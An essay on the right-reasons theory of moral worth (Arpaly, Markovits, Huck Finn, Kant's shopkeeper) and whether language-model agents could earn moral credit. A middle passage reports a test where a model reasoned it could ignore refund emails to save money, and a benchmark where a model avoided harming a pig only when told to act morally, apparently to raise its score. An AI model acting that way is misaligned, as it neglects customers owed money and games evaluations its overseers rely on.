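# The Right-Reasons Account of Moral Worth and Whether It Applies to Artificial Agents

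## What moral worth is, and what it would mean for a machine to have it

Moral worth is the credit that an agent deserves for doing the right thing. Philosophers distinguish it from the rightness of the act, because people often do the right thing from motives that earn them no credit. According to the right-reasons account, a leading theory of moral worth, a right act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not the agent thinks of those reasons as moral. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits developed the account separately, and Arpaly later extended it with Timothy Schroeder. Their examples concern human beings, but the short form of the account does not mention humans, and software now issues refunds and gives advice, acts for which a person might deserve credit or blame. Whether a machine could deserve credit depends on what each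 part of the account requires and on how the machine works.

### Right acts and creditable acts

The standard example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) and appears in *Do Your Duty*, God and the Good Life's teaching selection from that book. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price and does not overcharge inexperienced customers, because honest dealing is good for trade. His pricing is right, and Kant never denied it, but he acts for his own advantage, so few people would give him moral credit.

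In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly compares two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because an accountant urged it. The gifts do equal good, but the donors do not deserve equal praise. Similarly, a person who is rude to colleagues after receiving grave news deserves less blame than a genius who is rude out of contempt for "lesser minds".

Philosophers who don't follow Kant also draw this distinction. Arpaly quotes the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who held that the motive makes no difference to the morality of an act but matters a great deal to our estimate of the agent. A utilitarian can judge a donation by the happiness it produces and still think better of a donor who gives out of compassion. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) likewise holds that philosophers can debate the conditions of moral worth before they settle which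 acts are right, although she ends by arguing that her own conditions fit badly with utilitarianism.

Deserving praise is also different from receiving it. Arpaly asks whether praise would be warranted, which leaves open whether anyone ought to voice it. So neither a customer who thanks a chatbot nor a company that thinks it silly to thank software has shown whether the chatbot deserves thanks.

### Reasons for an act and reasons for which someone acts

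The account requires a distinction between two uses of the word "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, while a motivating reason is the consideration for which somebody acted. Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), use the case of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which would be a motivating reason but not a normative one.

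Some explanations of an act cite neither a fact that favours it nor a consideration on which the agent acted. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so no such fact favours the killing. His believing it explains the killing, but it is not the consideration on which he acts, because he deliberates about what she did rather than about his own beliefs. This distinction matters for machines because "the model did it because of its training" explains an act without yet identifying any consideration on which the model acted.

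Right-making features are the facts about an act that make it right. *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (Fearnley, 2022) gives as examples the facts that an act relieves suffering, respects personhood or increases welfare. On the right-reasons account, a right act has moral worth only when these features are the agent's motivating reasons. On the Kantian view, by contrast, a right act has moral worth when the agent does it because it is right.

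The two views agree about the shopkeeper but disagree about people such as the professor in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023). During a pandemic, she gives her students extensions because she cares about their well-being, though she mistakenly believes that university policy makes this wrong. Right-reasons theorists give her credit because the students' well-being is what makes the extensions right. Kantians such as Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King do not, because she was not trying to do the right thing and, in their view, did it by accident.

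Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that an accidentally right act earns no credit, but it is less obvious what "accidentally" means. Profit will sooner or later give the shopkeeper a reason to cheat, but Arpaly argues that this unreliability is not what makes his honesty accidental. In her thought experiment, an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right acts. The shopkeeper's honesty would still seem accidental in that world, because what attracts him to fair pricing has nothing to do with what makes it right.

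### Two ways of wanting to do what is right

Philosophers distinguish two readings of the ambiguous sentence "she wants to do what is right", *de re* and *de dicto*. Howard illustrates the distinction in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*. If Jules sees a particular burger and wants it without knowing that it is a Big Kahuna burger, he wants a Big Kahuna burger *de re*, meaning that he wants a thing that happens to be one. If he has heard of Big Kahuna burgers and wants one under that name, his desire is *de dicto*.

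A person with *de dicto* concern for rightness wants to do whatever is right, and thinks of it in those terms. A person with *de re* concern cares about the things that are in fact morally important, such as a friend's welfare or a promise, and may never think of them as moral matters. Michael Smith, in a passage that Tal and Tierney quote, argued that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the fortunes of their friends, and called it a "fetish" to care only about doing what one believes to be right. Defenders of the right-reasons account agree with Smith at least that *de re* concern is what earns moral credit.

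Howard points out that Kant's shopkeeper also wants what is right *de re*, since he wants to treat his customers honestly and honest treatment is right. But he wants this only as a means to profit. The account must therefore require the agent to care, for their own sake, about the features that make an act right, and not just to want to do an act that happens to be right.

### How developers build a language model

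The artificial agents discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The model can handle a subject such as honesty because its weights helped it predict what people write, not because anyone wrote in a rule about it.

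The resulting model can continue text, but it is not yet much of an assistant. Developers next give it what *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) calls post-training, which combines supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the model trains on examples of good replies, and the program adjusts the weights much as before. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies or whole sequences of actions, and a scoring method assigns each a number. The scores may come from human raters, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check. This number is the reward signal. The program uses it to change the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, which does not imply that the model wants reward.

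Once a company puts the model to use, its weights normally stay fixed. Conversations differ because of the text the model receives, which includes the company's instructions, the customer's messages, and the records the model looks up. Surrounding software lets it keep notes and take actions such as sending money. The model can therefore respond to a new fact, like an error in one invoice, without any change to its weights or any reward signal.

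### Meeting a requirement functionally

Much of the right-reasons account can be applied to machines without settling the long dispute over whether they feel anything, if its requirements are read functionally. A system meets a requirement functionally when it has states that play the required causal role, whatever those states are made of or feel like. An artificial heart meets the requirement of pumping blood in this way. For a motivating reason, the role is roughly that the system registers a fact, and the registered fact steers what the system does. If the fact were absent, the behaviour should change, unless another motive would have produced it anyway.

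Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a functional reading of a related idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. On their reading, strategic citizens fall short because they will stop complying when cheating pays, while committed citizens will keep to the principles even then. They argue that a system without feelings could in principle be just as steadfast, through training, a written constitution that guides it, or surrounding software that intercepts improper actions. They do not think that present systems have the full moral powers Rawls ascribed to persons.

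Steadfastness is not enough for moral worth. The shopkeeper in the invisible-hand world is completely steadfast. A filter that blocks every dishonest transaction would make a shop's software dependable, but the software might still not represent what customers are due. For an act to have moral worth, the fact that guides it must be one of the facts that make it right. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar come close to this requirement when they suggest that researchers might inspect a model's internal representations for evidence that the principles of justice motivate its behavior.

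### A refund that nobody asked for

Suppose an online shop uses an assistant model to handle refunds. A customer writes to ask when a parcel will arrive. The model opens the order and finds that the shop charged $60 for a $40 kettle, which the customer has not noticed. The model refunds the extra $20 and explains the mistake.

The repayment is right, and the customer is $20 better off whatever lay behind it. But at least three motives could have produced it:

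- The money is the customer's. The model registers that the shop is holding $20 to which it has no claim, and returns the money for that reason.
- The rules require it. The shop's instructions tell the model to correct billing errors, and the model complies. Had they told it to leave unnoticed errors alone, it would have complied with that.
- Repayment earns a good rating. Pleased customers give high scores, and the model acts to get them.

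The model that acts for ratings is like Kant's shopkeeper, who acts for profit. The rule-follower is harder to classify, because following an employer's legitimate instructions can itself be a duty. But the shop would owe the customer $20 even if it had never written a rule about billing errors. The rule is therefore at most a small part of what makes the repayment right, and a model that responds only to the rule does not act on the main reason.

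Tests have already produced something similar. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models compete at running simulated vending businesses. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still came out ahead. At one point Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so. This reasoning treats a customer's claim only as a cost. GPT-5.6 Sol treated its customers better, but the refund total doesn't show whether it paid out of regard for what they were owed or because paying was good for business.

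A model might also repay because repaying is what a moral agent would do, which is concern for rightness *de dicto*. *HarvestBench* (2026), a test of whether models will give up resources to avoid killing animals, found reasoning of this sort. Told to act morally, GPT-5.6 Terra used extra fuel to steer a tractor around a pig, saying that hitting it was something "a genuinely moral agent would avoid". Under neutral instructions, the same model in the same situation called the pig "just an obstacle" and drove on. *HarvestBench* concludes that the model was working out how to raise its score, but the quoted words would fit a sincere wish to be moral equally well. On the right-reasons account, moral worth depends on whether the model steered away because the pig itself mattered, and on either reading it did not.

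Applied to the refund, the account and its later refinements come to six requirements:

1. The repayment must be right. If the $20 was a delivery charge that the customer had agreed to pay, there is no right act for the model to get credit for.
2. The model must register the fact that makes repayment right, namely that the money belongs to the customer. Detecting that two numbers in a record do not match falls short of this.
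3. That fact must move the model. A model could register whose money it is and then pay only because of the rule.
4. The fact must matter for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Markovits the case of someone who runs into a burning house because a child is trapped there, but who wants to save the child only for the praise and reward. A model that attends to customers' claims only because satisfied customers give high ratings is in the same position.
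5. The depth of the concern affects how much credit the model deserves. Returning $20 when nothing stands in the way takes little. It takes more when the shop is pressing the model to protect its margins.
6. In Arpaly and Schroeder's version, the concern must be an intrinsic desire for the right or the good, which they call good will.

The list does not include a belief that repaying is the moral thing to do. A model that regarded the repayment as routine bookkeeping could still qualify, provided it repaid because the customer had a claim to the money.

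## Arpaly: responding to the features that make an act right

The requirements about motive and depth of concern come from a formula that Arpaly proposed in 2002 and expanded a year later in *Unprincipled Virtue*. Under its right-reasons clause, a person deserves praise for right acts done in response to the features that make them right. Under its concern clause, she deserves more praise, other things being equal, the stronger the *de re* moral concern that led her to act.

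The formula does not list the features that make an act right, and Arpaly admits that the account is incomplete without such a list. Driver, in a review of *Unprincipled Virtue*, thinks the gap may be an advantage, since the case for praising a person then does not depend on a particular theory of right action. A utilitarian who lists happiness and a Kantian who lists respect for persons can both use the formula.

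### Why reliable profit earns no credit

To explain why Kant's shopkeeper earns no credit even in the invisible-hand world, Arpaly compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal. This reader has picked a superb novel, but for a reason of no interest to a literary critic. Even if the most scandalous novels happened to be the best ones every year, his choosing them for the scandal would not show literary taste.

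In later work Arpaly states the point more generally: a motive confers moral worth only if there is a tight relation between what the person wants and what morality is about. It is not enough that the motive regularly produces right acts, or that it would have produced them in many other circumstances. A person who gives to charity for the tax deduction lacks that relation however often he gives, so even a perfect record of right acts can have no moral worth.

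### Ron, who wants to do the right thing

Kantians locate the tight relation in the agent's will to do what is right. Barbara Herman, whose version Arpaly quotes, holds that a moral motive must give the agent an interest in the rightness of his act, so that he does not act rightly by accident. Arpaly argues that this interest is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral worth.

Arpaly argues that wanting to do the right thing is not sufficient for an act to have moral worth. She imagines an extremist called Ron, who sees nothing wrong with killing in general but thinks it wrong to kill another Jew. He badly wants Tamara dead, but she is Jewish, so he refrains from killing her because he wants to do the right thing. Refraining is right, but for reasons that have nothing to do with Tamara's ethnicity. Had she not been Jewish, Ron would have seen nothing wrong with killing her. Arpaly concludes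 that he does the right thing by accident and deserves no praise for it.

A Kantian can reply that Ron's problem is ignorance, and that the will to do right earns credit when moral knowledge guides it. Arpaly grants that this combination might be enough. But although ignorance led Ron to mistake a bad reason for a moral one, it could also lead someone acting for a moral reason to mistake it for something else.

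### Huckleberry Finn and inverse akrasia

Philosophers use the Greek word *akrasia* for acting against one's own best judgment. A typical example is a smoker who lights up after deciding to quit. In what Arpaly calls inverse akrasia, the judgment is mistaken and the person does the right thing by acting against it. Many such cases are of no moral interest, such as Donald Davidson's example of a man who decides not to brush his teeth and then brushes them anyway.

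Arpaly's main example is the hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is traveling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. As the raft nears free territory, he feels guilty about Miss Watson, who owns Jim and never did Huck any harm, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men hunting for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and keeps them from looking by pretending the man is his father, sick with smallpox. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong out of weakness.

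Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the episode as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, which sympathy wins. By sympathy he means fellow-feeling of every kind, including pity and a reluctance to bring misfortune on someone, which he insists is not a judgment about what one ought to do. On his reading, all the reasons in the chapter support conscience. Huck argues with himself about ownership and what he owes Miss Watson, and each time he concludes that his conscience is right. When Jim calls him his only friend, Huck's resolve weakens and he feels ill, but he does not consider what friendship might require of him.

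Arpaly thinks Huck's reluctance to hand Jim over is largely a response to Jim's being a person, although Huck does not believe, even unconsciously, that he is doing right. On her reading, Huck has racist opinions, but his everyday reactions are more egalitarian than he knows. He is the opposite of someone who holds liberal opinions but crosses the road when a person of another race approaches. On the raft, he finds that Jim talks as he does, knows about as much as he does and shares his superstitions. He never draws a conclusion from this, but he starts to treat Jim as a person like himself, and at one point he surprises himself by apologising to him.

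For Arpaly, whether Huck deserves praise depends on what leads him to protect Jim. If it is some mechanism like the one that makes people fond of animals with big eyes, he is not acting for reasons, and he is a racist boy who happens to do something good. If Jim's personhood moves him, he is acting for the feature that makes the act right, and he is good despite being bad at moral theory.

The two readings may be closer than Arpaly suggests. The misfortune that awaits Jim is itself a strong reason not to hand him over, and Bennett counts reluctance to bring misfortune on someone as sympathy. A feeling that responds to what will happen to Jim is much more than a soft spot for big eyes, and it might satisfy the right-reasons clause even if Huck has no view, conscious or otherwise, about who counts as a person. The smallpox story also fits badly with the idea that Huck merely fails to go through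 with his plan, since a boy who was only unable to speak would not invent a reason for the men to keep away.

### Whether the novel supports Arpaly's reading

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that it does not, chiefly because of the last part of the book. Jim is held prisoner in a cabin, and Huck and Tom Sawyer could free him easily, but Tom prefers to stage an escape like those in adventure novels. For three weeks the boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and they hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick worked. He shows no particular concern for the other slaves he meets and never doubts that slavery is acceptable. After Jim gives up his own escape to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside", which lets him make an exception for Jim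 without changing his opinion of everyone else.

Clarke offers a more modest account of the scene with the slave hunters. He suggests that Huck has by then only come to feel, without being aware of it, that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves receive. This explains Huck's lie as well as Arpaly's account does, but Clarke thinks it would leave Huck without moral worth on Arpaly's own terms, because he would not be responding to Jim's humanity. That conclusion is too quick, because Clarke's Huck also thinks that Jim ought to remain near his wife and children and be spared the harsher labour of the plantations down the river. Those are real reasons against handing Jim over, if not the most important ones, so Huck might still deserve some credit. Clarke's point about evidence is stronger. He accepts that people can deserve praise for inverse akratic acts, but he doubts that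 anyone can identify the unconscious perception behind a particular act when several similar ones would explain it equally well.

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, denies that Huck acts against his judgment. When Twain read the chapter aloud on a tour in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck cannot tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If so, Huck has no settled judgment to act against. Holton calls what Arpaly describes "moral blindsight", after patients who steer around obstacles while apparently unaware of seeing them. He thinks it is possible but rare. People like to think well of themselves, so a person with good reasons will usually find them. Sympathy also tends to produce moral belief, much as seeing a thing normally makes one believe it is there.

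Arpaly, in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, replies that the interpretation of Twain does not matter, because the claim is only that Huck would deserve esteem if his motives were as described. Holton is not satisfied, because readers form their good opinion of Huck over many pages, and we cannot rewrite those pages and assume the opinion will stay the same. A similar worry applies to the invisible-hand world, since our suspicion of the profit motive comes from a world where it often leads people to cheat.

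Arpaly also gives a plainer example than the one from Twain. Ted drinks, gambles and has sex outside marriage, believes that all of this is wrong, and concludes that he is not much of a moral person. He says he cares instead about people not being miserable and his friends being happy. When his friend Clarissa is in a crisis, he buys her a drink because it will help her relax and talk, although he thinks that buying alcohol is immoral. If this is the right thing to do, and Clarissa's welfare is what makes it right, then Ted acts for the right reason while believing that he is doing wrong.

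Arpaly argues that a man who classes drinking as wicked can still mean what other people mean by "morality". She points out that Kant thought it wrong to sell one's hair, and no one infers that he was writing about some other subject.

Ted's case is enough for the argument against the Kantians if he deserves credit, because a single possible case shows that the will to do right is not necessary for moral worth. If Clarke and Holton are right, Arpaly loses only the claim that such people are common and easy to recognise.

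Philosophers also disagree about how much credit Huck would deserve if he had the motives Arpaly gives him. James Montmarquet argued that Huck's act is not praiseworthy because Huck lacks the belief that he should help Jim and so cannot act on it. Taylor (2012), in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, replies that many everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on moral beliefs about them. But Taylor also reverses Arpaly's order of explanation, claiming that Huck's response in helping Jim shapes his sense of Jim's humanity rather than resulting from it. That would be awkward for the right-reasons clause, because a perception that results from the response cannot be the reason for it.

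In *Moral agency under oppression*, Hirji (2024) argues that Jim's oppression affects how praiseworthy Huck can be. Jim is a grown man whose only available friend is a child who regards slaves as property and could end Jim's life at any moment. Hirji thinks the usual concepts of moral philosophy, including moral worth, don't capture how oppression structures what Jim and Huck can do. Arpaly's formula accounts for this only insofar as the situation shows something about Huck's motives.

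### How deep the concern goes

Two people can act for the same good reason and deserve different amounts of praise. Arpaly describes three philanthropists. The first cares so much about other people that she keeps helping them even when she is severely depressed. The second is a fair-weather benefactor, who helps as long as no serious trouble of her own clouds her mind. The third gives on a whim when a charity calls on a Sunday morning, she thinks "why not?", and her credit card happens to be near the bed.

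Arpaly thinks the depressed philanthropist and the fair-weather one have the same motive in different strengths, whereas Kant would say that the first acts from duty and the second from inclination. Similarly, two people may both go to the gym for their health, though one cares more about it. Even the woman with the credit card acts for a moral reason, but her concern is so shallow that the phone call and the position of the card explain her gift better than her concern does.

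Struggling to do the right thing does not always count in a person's favour. Kant also imagined a cold-hearted philanthropist who has to force himself to help even in the best of times. Like the depressed philanthropist, he does not enjoy helping, but on the obvious reading his difficulty shows that his concern is half-hearted, while hers shows that her concern survives grief.

Arpaly compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Goebbels recorded feeling sudden compassion for the regime's victims, which he considered a weakness and blamed on fatigue. Suppose that, when tired, he gives in and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, for the same reason that Huck protects Jim. He too acts rightly against his own judgment. But he normally overcomes his compassion with little effort and gives in to it only when he is exhausted, whereas Huck doesn't need to be exhausted to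 protect Jim. Goebbels therefore deserves very little credit, even though his act satisfies the right-reasons clause.

Arpaly treats concern as a form of desire but leaves the theory of desire for another occasion, and offers three signs by which to judge its depth:

- **Motivation:** the more a person cares about something, the more it takes to stop her from acting for its sake.
- **Attention:** a bird-lover notices the bird on the roof, and a person who cares about others notices that a colleague is in distress or that a joke may hurt someone.
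- **Emotion:** a morally concerned person tends to feel guilt at the thought of doing wrong, and anger when she reads about atrocities.

Concern does not consist in any of these, because each can vary independently of it. A thirsty person may crave a soda more intensely than she feels anything for her friends, yet still care more about her friends. As Arpaly later remarked, "he cares about morality" can be true of a man who is asleep, when he is noticing and doing nothing. Conscious approval does not make a concern deep either, since a woman can love a man deeply while believing she should not.

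Emotional evidence is especially easy to misread. Bennett attributed the stomach pains of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to his overriding his sympathy for the people he murdered. Holton points out that Himmler was already discussing the pains with his fiancée in 1928, and that he told his officers to be decent only to those of their own blood.

Conduct can also mislead us about what a person cares about. Arpaly imagines a teacher named Steve whose blind work ethic has kept him from missing a class in twenty-six years. He would have been just as punctual managing child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory, so his attendance doesn't show devotion to his students. Years of regular conduct are evidence of deep concern, but drill can make a soldier who has no courage as dependable as a brave one.

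Driver would give conduct a larger role. In her view, what ultimately matters is the difference a person's behaviour makes or could reasonably be expected to make, and this separates Huck from people who do terrible things while feeling tormented about it. Arpaly can agree that the tormented wrongdoer earns no praise, because he has done nothing right. Driver and Arpaly disagree about why his torment counts for so little. Driver discounts it because it doesn't change what he does, while Arpaly thinks its failure to change what he does shows how shallow it is.

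### Blame, indifference and honest mistakes

The account of blame mirrors the account of praise. Suppose Jeanne is rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If she comes from a place where "shut up" is a common phrase and has never met anyone who minded it, she has made an innocent mistake. If she is letting off steam after a long day and ignores the obvious fact that she will hurt him, she shows a lack of good will. If she is rude because she enjoys hurting people, she shows ill will and deserves more blame for the same remark. Still, an indifferent person can be worse than a malicious one. Someone who would kill for profit, for example, is worse than someone who enjoys unnerving his staff.

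Indifference can affect what people see as well as what they do. One mother, for example, treats her adult son like a child and cannot understand paternalism however often people explain it. Mary, by contrast, knows she ought to post a friend's book back and feels guilty, but she doesn't post it because it is freezing outside.

The more concern a right act would have taken, the less blame a person deserves for failing to do it. A grieving person who fails to be kind shows less indifference than a cheerful person who fails in the same way. Arpaly suggests that hiding Jews from the Nazis may have been a duty, but one that required such rare concern that people who failed to do it showed hardly any indifference.

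On this view, ignorance of fact excuses when it is honest, meaning that greater moral concern would not have prevented or cured it. Arpaly's 2003 book gives the example of Solomon, who grows up in a remote farming community, never has a chance to discuss science or philosophy with a woman, and believes that women are worse than men at abstract thought. At that stage, his belief may be an honest mistake. If he still holds it after some time at a modern university among female professors and students, it is prejudice and does not excuse him.

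Arpaly uses cases like Huck and Ted to argue that moral ignorance, unlike factual ignorance, does not excuse. Honest factual ignorance cancels both blame and praise. A woman who gives someone poison believing it is vitamins is not to blame, and a woman who gives vitamins believing they are poison earns no esteem. If moral ignorance worked the same way, it would excuse a sincere Nazi who thinks murder is his duty, but it would also take away the credit of anyone who does right while thinking it wrong. Arpaly rejects this parallel because she holds that Huck and Ted deserve credit. The argument is valid, but it will not persuade those who deny that they deserve it. Michael Zimmerman, who thinks moral ignorance does excuse, is prepared to call Huck blameworthy.

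### The two clauses and the refund

Under the right-reasons clause, the shop's assistant earns credit for returning the $20 only if it does so because the money belongs to the customer. An assistant that works for ratings would earn none, even if the scoring never rewarded a wrong act. An assistant might also resemble Ron. Suppose it believes that fairness forbids keeping a subscriber's money but not an occasional buyer's. This customer subscribes, and the assistant returns the $20 because it aims to be fair. It would earn no credit, because the subscription has no bearing on whose money it is.

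An assistant that was the counterpart of Huck would accept a bad principle and fail to follow it. It would say, when asked about ethics, that an overpayment belongs to the shop once the customer has let it pass, and it might describe its own refund as an error. If it refunds the money because it is the customer's, it still satisfies the clause. But training could instead have left an assistant with a mere habit of issuing refunds whenever two figures differ, and a single refund would look the same in either case. Clarke's difficulty about Huck also applies here, although with software one can at least run the scene again with a detail changed. If the extra $20 were a delivery charge that the customer had agreed to, an assistant that responds to whose money it is would keep it for the shop.

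Arpaly's later paper contains a test for distinguishing the two kinds of moral concern. A clever teacher convinces two good people, Diana and Deirdre, that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana, who cares about morality *de dicto*, starts doing it. Deirdre, who cares *de re* about the people affected, still refuses, and says that if this is wrong she does not want to be right. One could likewise try to convince the assistant that morality requires shops to keep unnoticed overpayments. If it then stopped returning them, its concern was probably for rightness as such. If it kept returning them, it might care about the customer's claim, but it might also just have a habit that no moral argument would change. The test works for Diana and Deirdre because we already know that each has one kind of concern or the other.

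The shop's rule about billing errors need not disqualify the assistant, since Arpaly allows for mixed motives. A student who has always wanted to study calculus but doubts her ability may sign up only because her degree requires such a course. It would be unfair to treat her like a classmate with no interest in the subject. Similarly, the rule might prompt an assistant to do something it also had a good reason of its own to do.

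How much credit the assistant deserves depends on the concern clause. An assistant that repays only when the shop has set no targets is like the fair-weather philanthropist. One that repays because that reply was picked at random from the possible ones is closer to the woman with the credit card by her bed. Signs of deeper concern would include continuing to repay customers when the manager complains about margins, and noticing the overcharge at all when the customer had asked only about a parcel. In a person, guilt at the thought of keeping the money would be further evidence. An assistant without feelings could not provide it, but emotion is only a sign of concern, so its absence would not prove that the assistant had none.

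## Markovits: matching the agent's reasons to the reasons that justify the act

Under Arpaly's concern clause, a person deserves more praise the more deeply she cares, but the clause does not specify how deeply she ought to care. Markovits uses a match between reasons rather than a scale of concern. Her Coincident Reasons Thesis, proposed in 2010, holds that an act has moral worth just when "my motivating reasons for acting coincide with the reasons morally justifying the action". Kant's shopkeeper fails this condition because he charges honest prices for profit, which is not what justifies them.

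Toppinen (2018) points out in *From duty for the right reasons* that a view of this kind combines two claims. The first is that acting for the reasons that make an act right is necessary for moral worth. The second is that it is sufficient, so the agent need not also believe that the act is right. Critics have produced counterexamples to both claims.

### Which reasons have to coincide

Someone who runs into a burning house only for praise can truthfully say that he is going in because a child is trapped there, and this fact also justifies the rescue. His reasons seem to match the justifying ones, but the child's danger matters to him only as a means to praise. The match must therefore be between non-instrumental reasons, meaning that what the agent acts on for its own sake must be what justifies the act in its own right.

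The short formula leaves open whether the justifying reasons depend on the facts or on the agent's evidence. Suppose the shop's assistant, without opening the order, correctly guesses that the shop overcharged the customer by $20 and refunds the money. If the facts alone justify acts, the customer's claim to the money justifies the refund. The assistant gave the refund because it believed the money was the customer's, so its reasons match the justifying ones, even though its guess was merely lucky. If justifying reasons depend on evidence, the assistant had no good reason to give the refund, so its motive matched no justifying reason.

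The thesis handles this case better on the evidence reading, which Markovits's remarks about belief also support. In a passage that Sharadin (2018) quotes in *Consequentialism and Moral Worth*, Markovits suggests that something like the thesis also describes justified belief, which we have when we believe "in response to our evidence". But on this reading, if a corrupted record showed an overcharge that never happened, repaying it would be right and could earn credit, even though the shop owed nothing. Philosophers debate whether rightness depends on the facts (objectivism) or on the agent's perspective (perspectivism). *One Desire Too Many* suggests that a family of worries about accidentally right acts presupposes one side of this debate.

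### Why Kantians should accept it

Markovits argues that Kantians should stop requiring that the agent be motivated by the act's rightness, and should accept the Coincident Reasons Thesis instead. On her account, a worthy agent performs an act for "the reasons for which the moral law requires it", rather than because the moral law requires it.

Suppose a woman ought to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. There must be some reason why the moral law requires this, so the requirement itself cannot be what makes it right. Kant's Formula of Humanity, the principle that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means, supplies such a reason, because a lie would manipulate the friend instead of letting her decide for herself. The woman acts for that reason if she is honest because she respects her friend as someone entitled to decide. If she is honest only because the law demands it,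 she acts on a fact that depends on that reason, and she may not care about the reason itself.

The coincidence of the agent's reasons with the reasons that justify the act also ties motive to rightness, which is what Kantians wanted from the motive of duty. The Kantian philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Philip Stratton-Lake also connect good motives with the reasons that make acts right. A Kantian who remains unconvinced has to show that the tie is too loose, and several of the proposed counterexamples are meant to show this.

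### The man who would have stayed with his dog

In an example that Toppinen traces to Markovits, a dog-lover risks his life to save a drowning stranger. Had his dog been with him, he would have refused to leave it or been too distracted to notice the stranger. The example is meant to show that the rescue still has moral worth. The man acted because a stranger was drowning, which is also the reason he ought to have acted.

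The dog has no bearing on what made the rescue right, so the man did not do the right thing by luck, even though he would so easily have let the stranger drown. His willingness to stay with the dog may show that he cares too much about dogs, which is a criticism of him, and he will deserve blame if he ever does leave a stranger to drown. But neither point changes what moved him this time. If credit for a rescue required that nothing could have kept the rescuer on the shore, hardly any rescuer would earn it.

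Reliability is not sufficient for moral worth either, as the example of the shopkeeper in the invisible-hand world shows. A good motive usually produces right acts in many circumstances, but on Markovits's view an act's moral worth depends on the agent's motive on that occasion.

What an agent would have done in other circumstances is still useful evidence of its reasons, provided the change removes the reason in question. If the man would have swum out just as eagerly to an empty boat, the stranger's danger was probably not his reason. Adding the dog leaves the reason for the rescue in place and introduces something that competes with it. The same applies to the shop's assistant. If it would also have paid $20 that nobody was owed, it was not responding to the customer's claim. If it would have kept the customer's $20 under orders to maximise profit, it may still have acted for the right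 reason when there were no such orders.

Arpaly could agree that the dog-lover deserves credit, but the concern clause would probably reduce it. Concern for strangers that gives way to the company of a dog is not very deep, even if it is deep enough to motivate a dangerous swim. On Markovits's thesis, the dog-lover loses no credit for this, as long as the stranger's danger moved him as it should have.

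### Jean, the sword and the sister

Paulina Sliwa argues that acting for the right reasons is not sufficient for moral worth. In her example, which Toppinen quotes, Jean's friend has missed the bus and will be embarrassed if she arrives late at an important meeting. Jean gives her a lift to spare her the embarrassment, and we are to assume that sparing her embarrassment is what makes the lift right. Sliwa thinks Jean did the right thing by fluke, even though it was no fluke that she spared her friend embarrassment. The same desire could lead Jean to do wrong, for instance by murdering an ex-boyfriend who embarrasses her friend.

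The dog-lover case supports Markovits here, because what Jean would do about an ex-boyfriend is a fact about another occasion. Sliwa accepts that the dog-lover's rescue has moral worth and that an act's actual motive determines whether it has moral worth, so she cannot base her objection only on what Jean would do on other occasions. She needs the stronger claim that a desire to spare a friend embarrassment has too little to do with rightness, even when it leads to the right act.

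Another reply Toppinen offers is that sparing the friend embarrassment is only part of what makes the lift right. Perhaps the lift is right because it benefits her *without significantly harming anyone else*, and a person who responded to that whole fact would be unlikely to commit murder. But Toppinen doubts that this solves the problem, because a feature that makes an act right in one setting may not in another, and Sliwa could build a better case around such a feature.

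Zoë Johnson King makes the same objection in a different way. In an example Toppinen gives in the spirit of hers, a swordswoman named Michonne chooses the sharper of two swords because she wants a sharp edge. She doesn't know that sharp swords also slice tomatoes cleanly. She quite reliably chooses swords that slice tomatoes well, but her choosing one seems somewhat accidental. If tomatoes had needed a blunt edge, she would have picked the wrong sword for slicing them. Likewise, according to the objection, someone moved by a right-making feature may do the right thing without being connected to its rightness.

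A defender of Markovits can question the comparison. Tomatoes might have been tougher, but it is harder to imagine a child's agony giving nobody any reason to help. This reply is incomplete, because a feature can always count in favour of an act without always making it right. For example, relieving a child's pain is wrong if the only painkiller belongs to another child who needs it more. But in that case there are also reasons against the act, and the agent's motive lacks a response to them.

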